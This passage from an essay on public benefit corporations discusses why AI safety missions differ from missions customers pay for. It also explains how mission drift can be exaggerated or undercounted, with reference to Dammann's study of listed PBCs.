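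These companies' missions differ from AI safety because customers will often pay for them. Vital Farms can charge more for eggs from hens kept on pasture, and Morrison & Foerster, a law firm that reviewed the first three PBC listings, called the company's mission intrinsic to its business model. Businesses may pay more for a reliable AI model, but many of the people a dangerous one could harm are not customers.

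The best-known cases also exaggerate how often missions fail, because a company that fires an idealistic chief executive or switches from shoes to AI chips gets more press than one that keeps its promises. Failures can also be undercounted. A company can keep its legal status for years while its managers gradually stop making sacrifices for its mission, and no filing would record the change. Dammann's study avoids the first problem by including every listed PBC he could find, but it compares charters, so it cannot detect a mission that has faded while the wording stayed the same.
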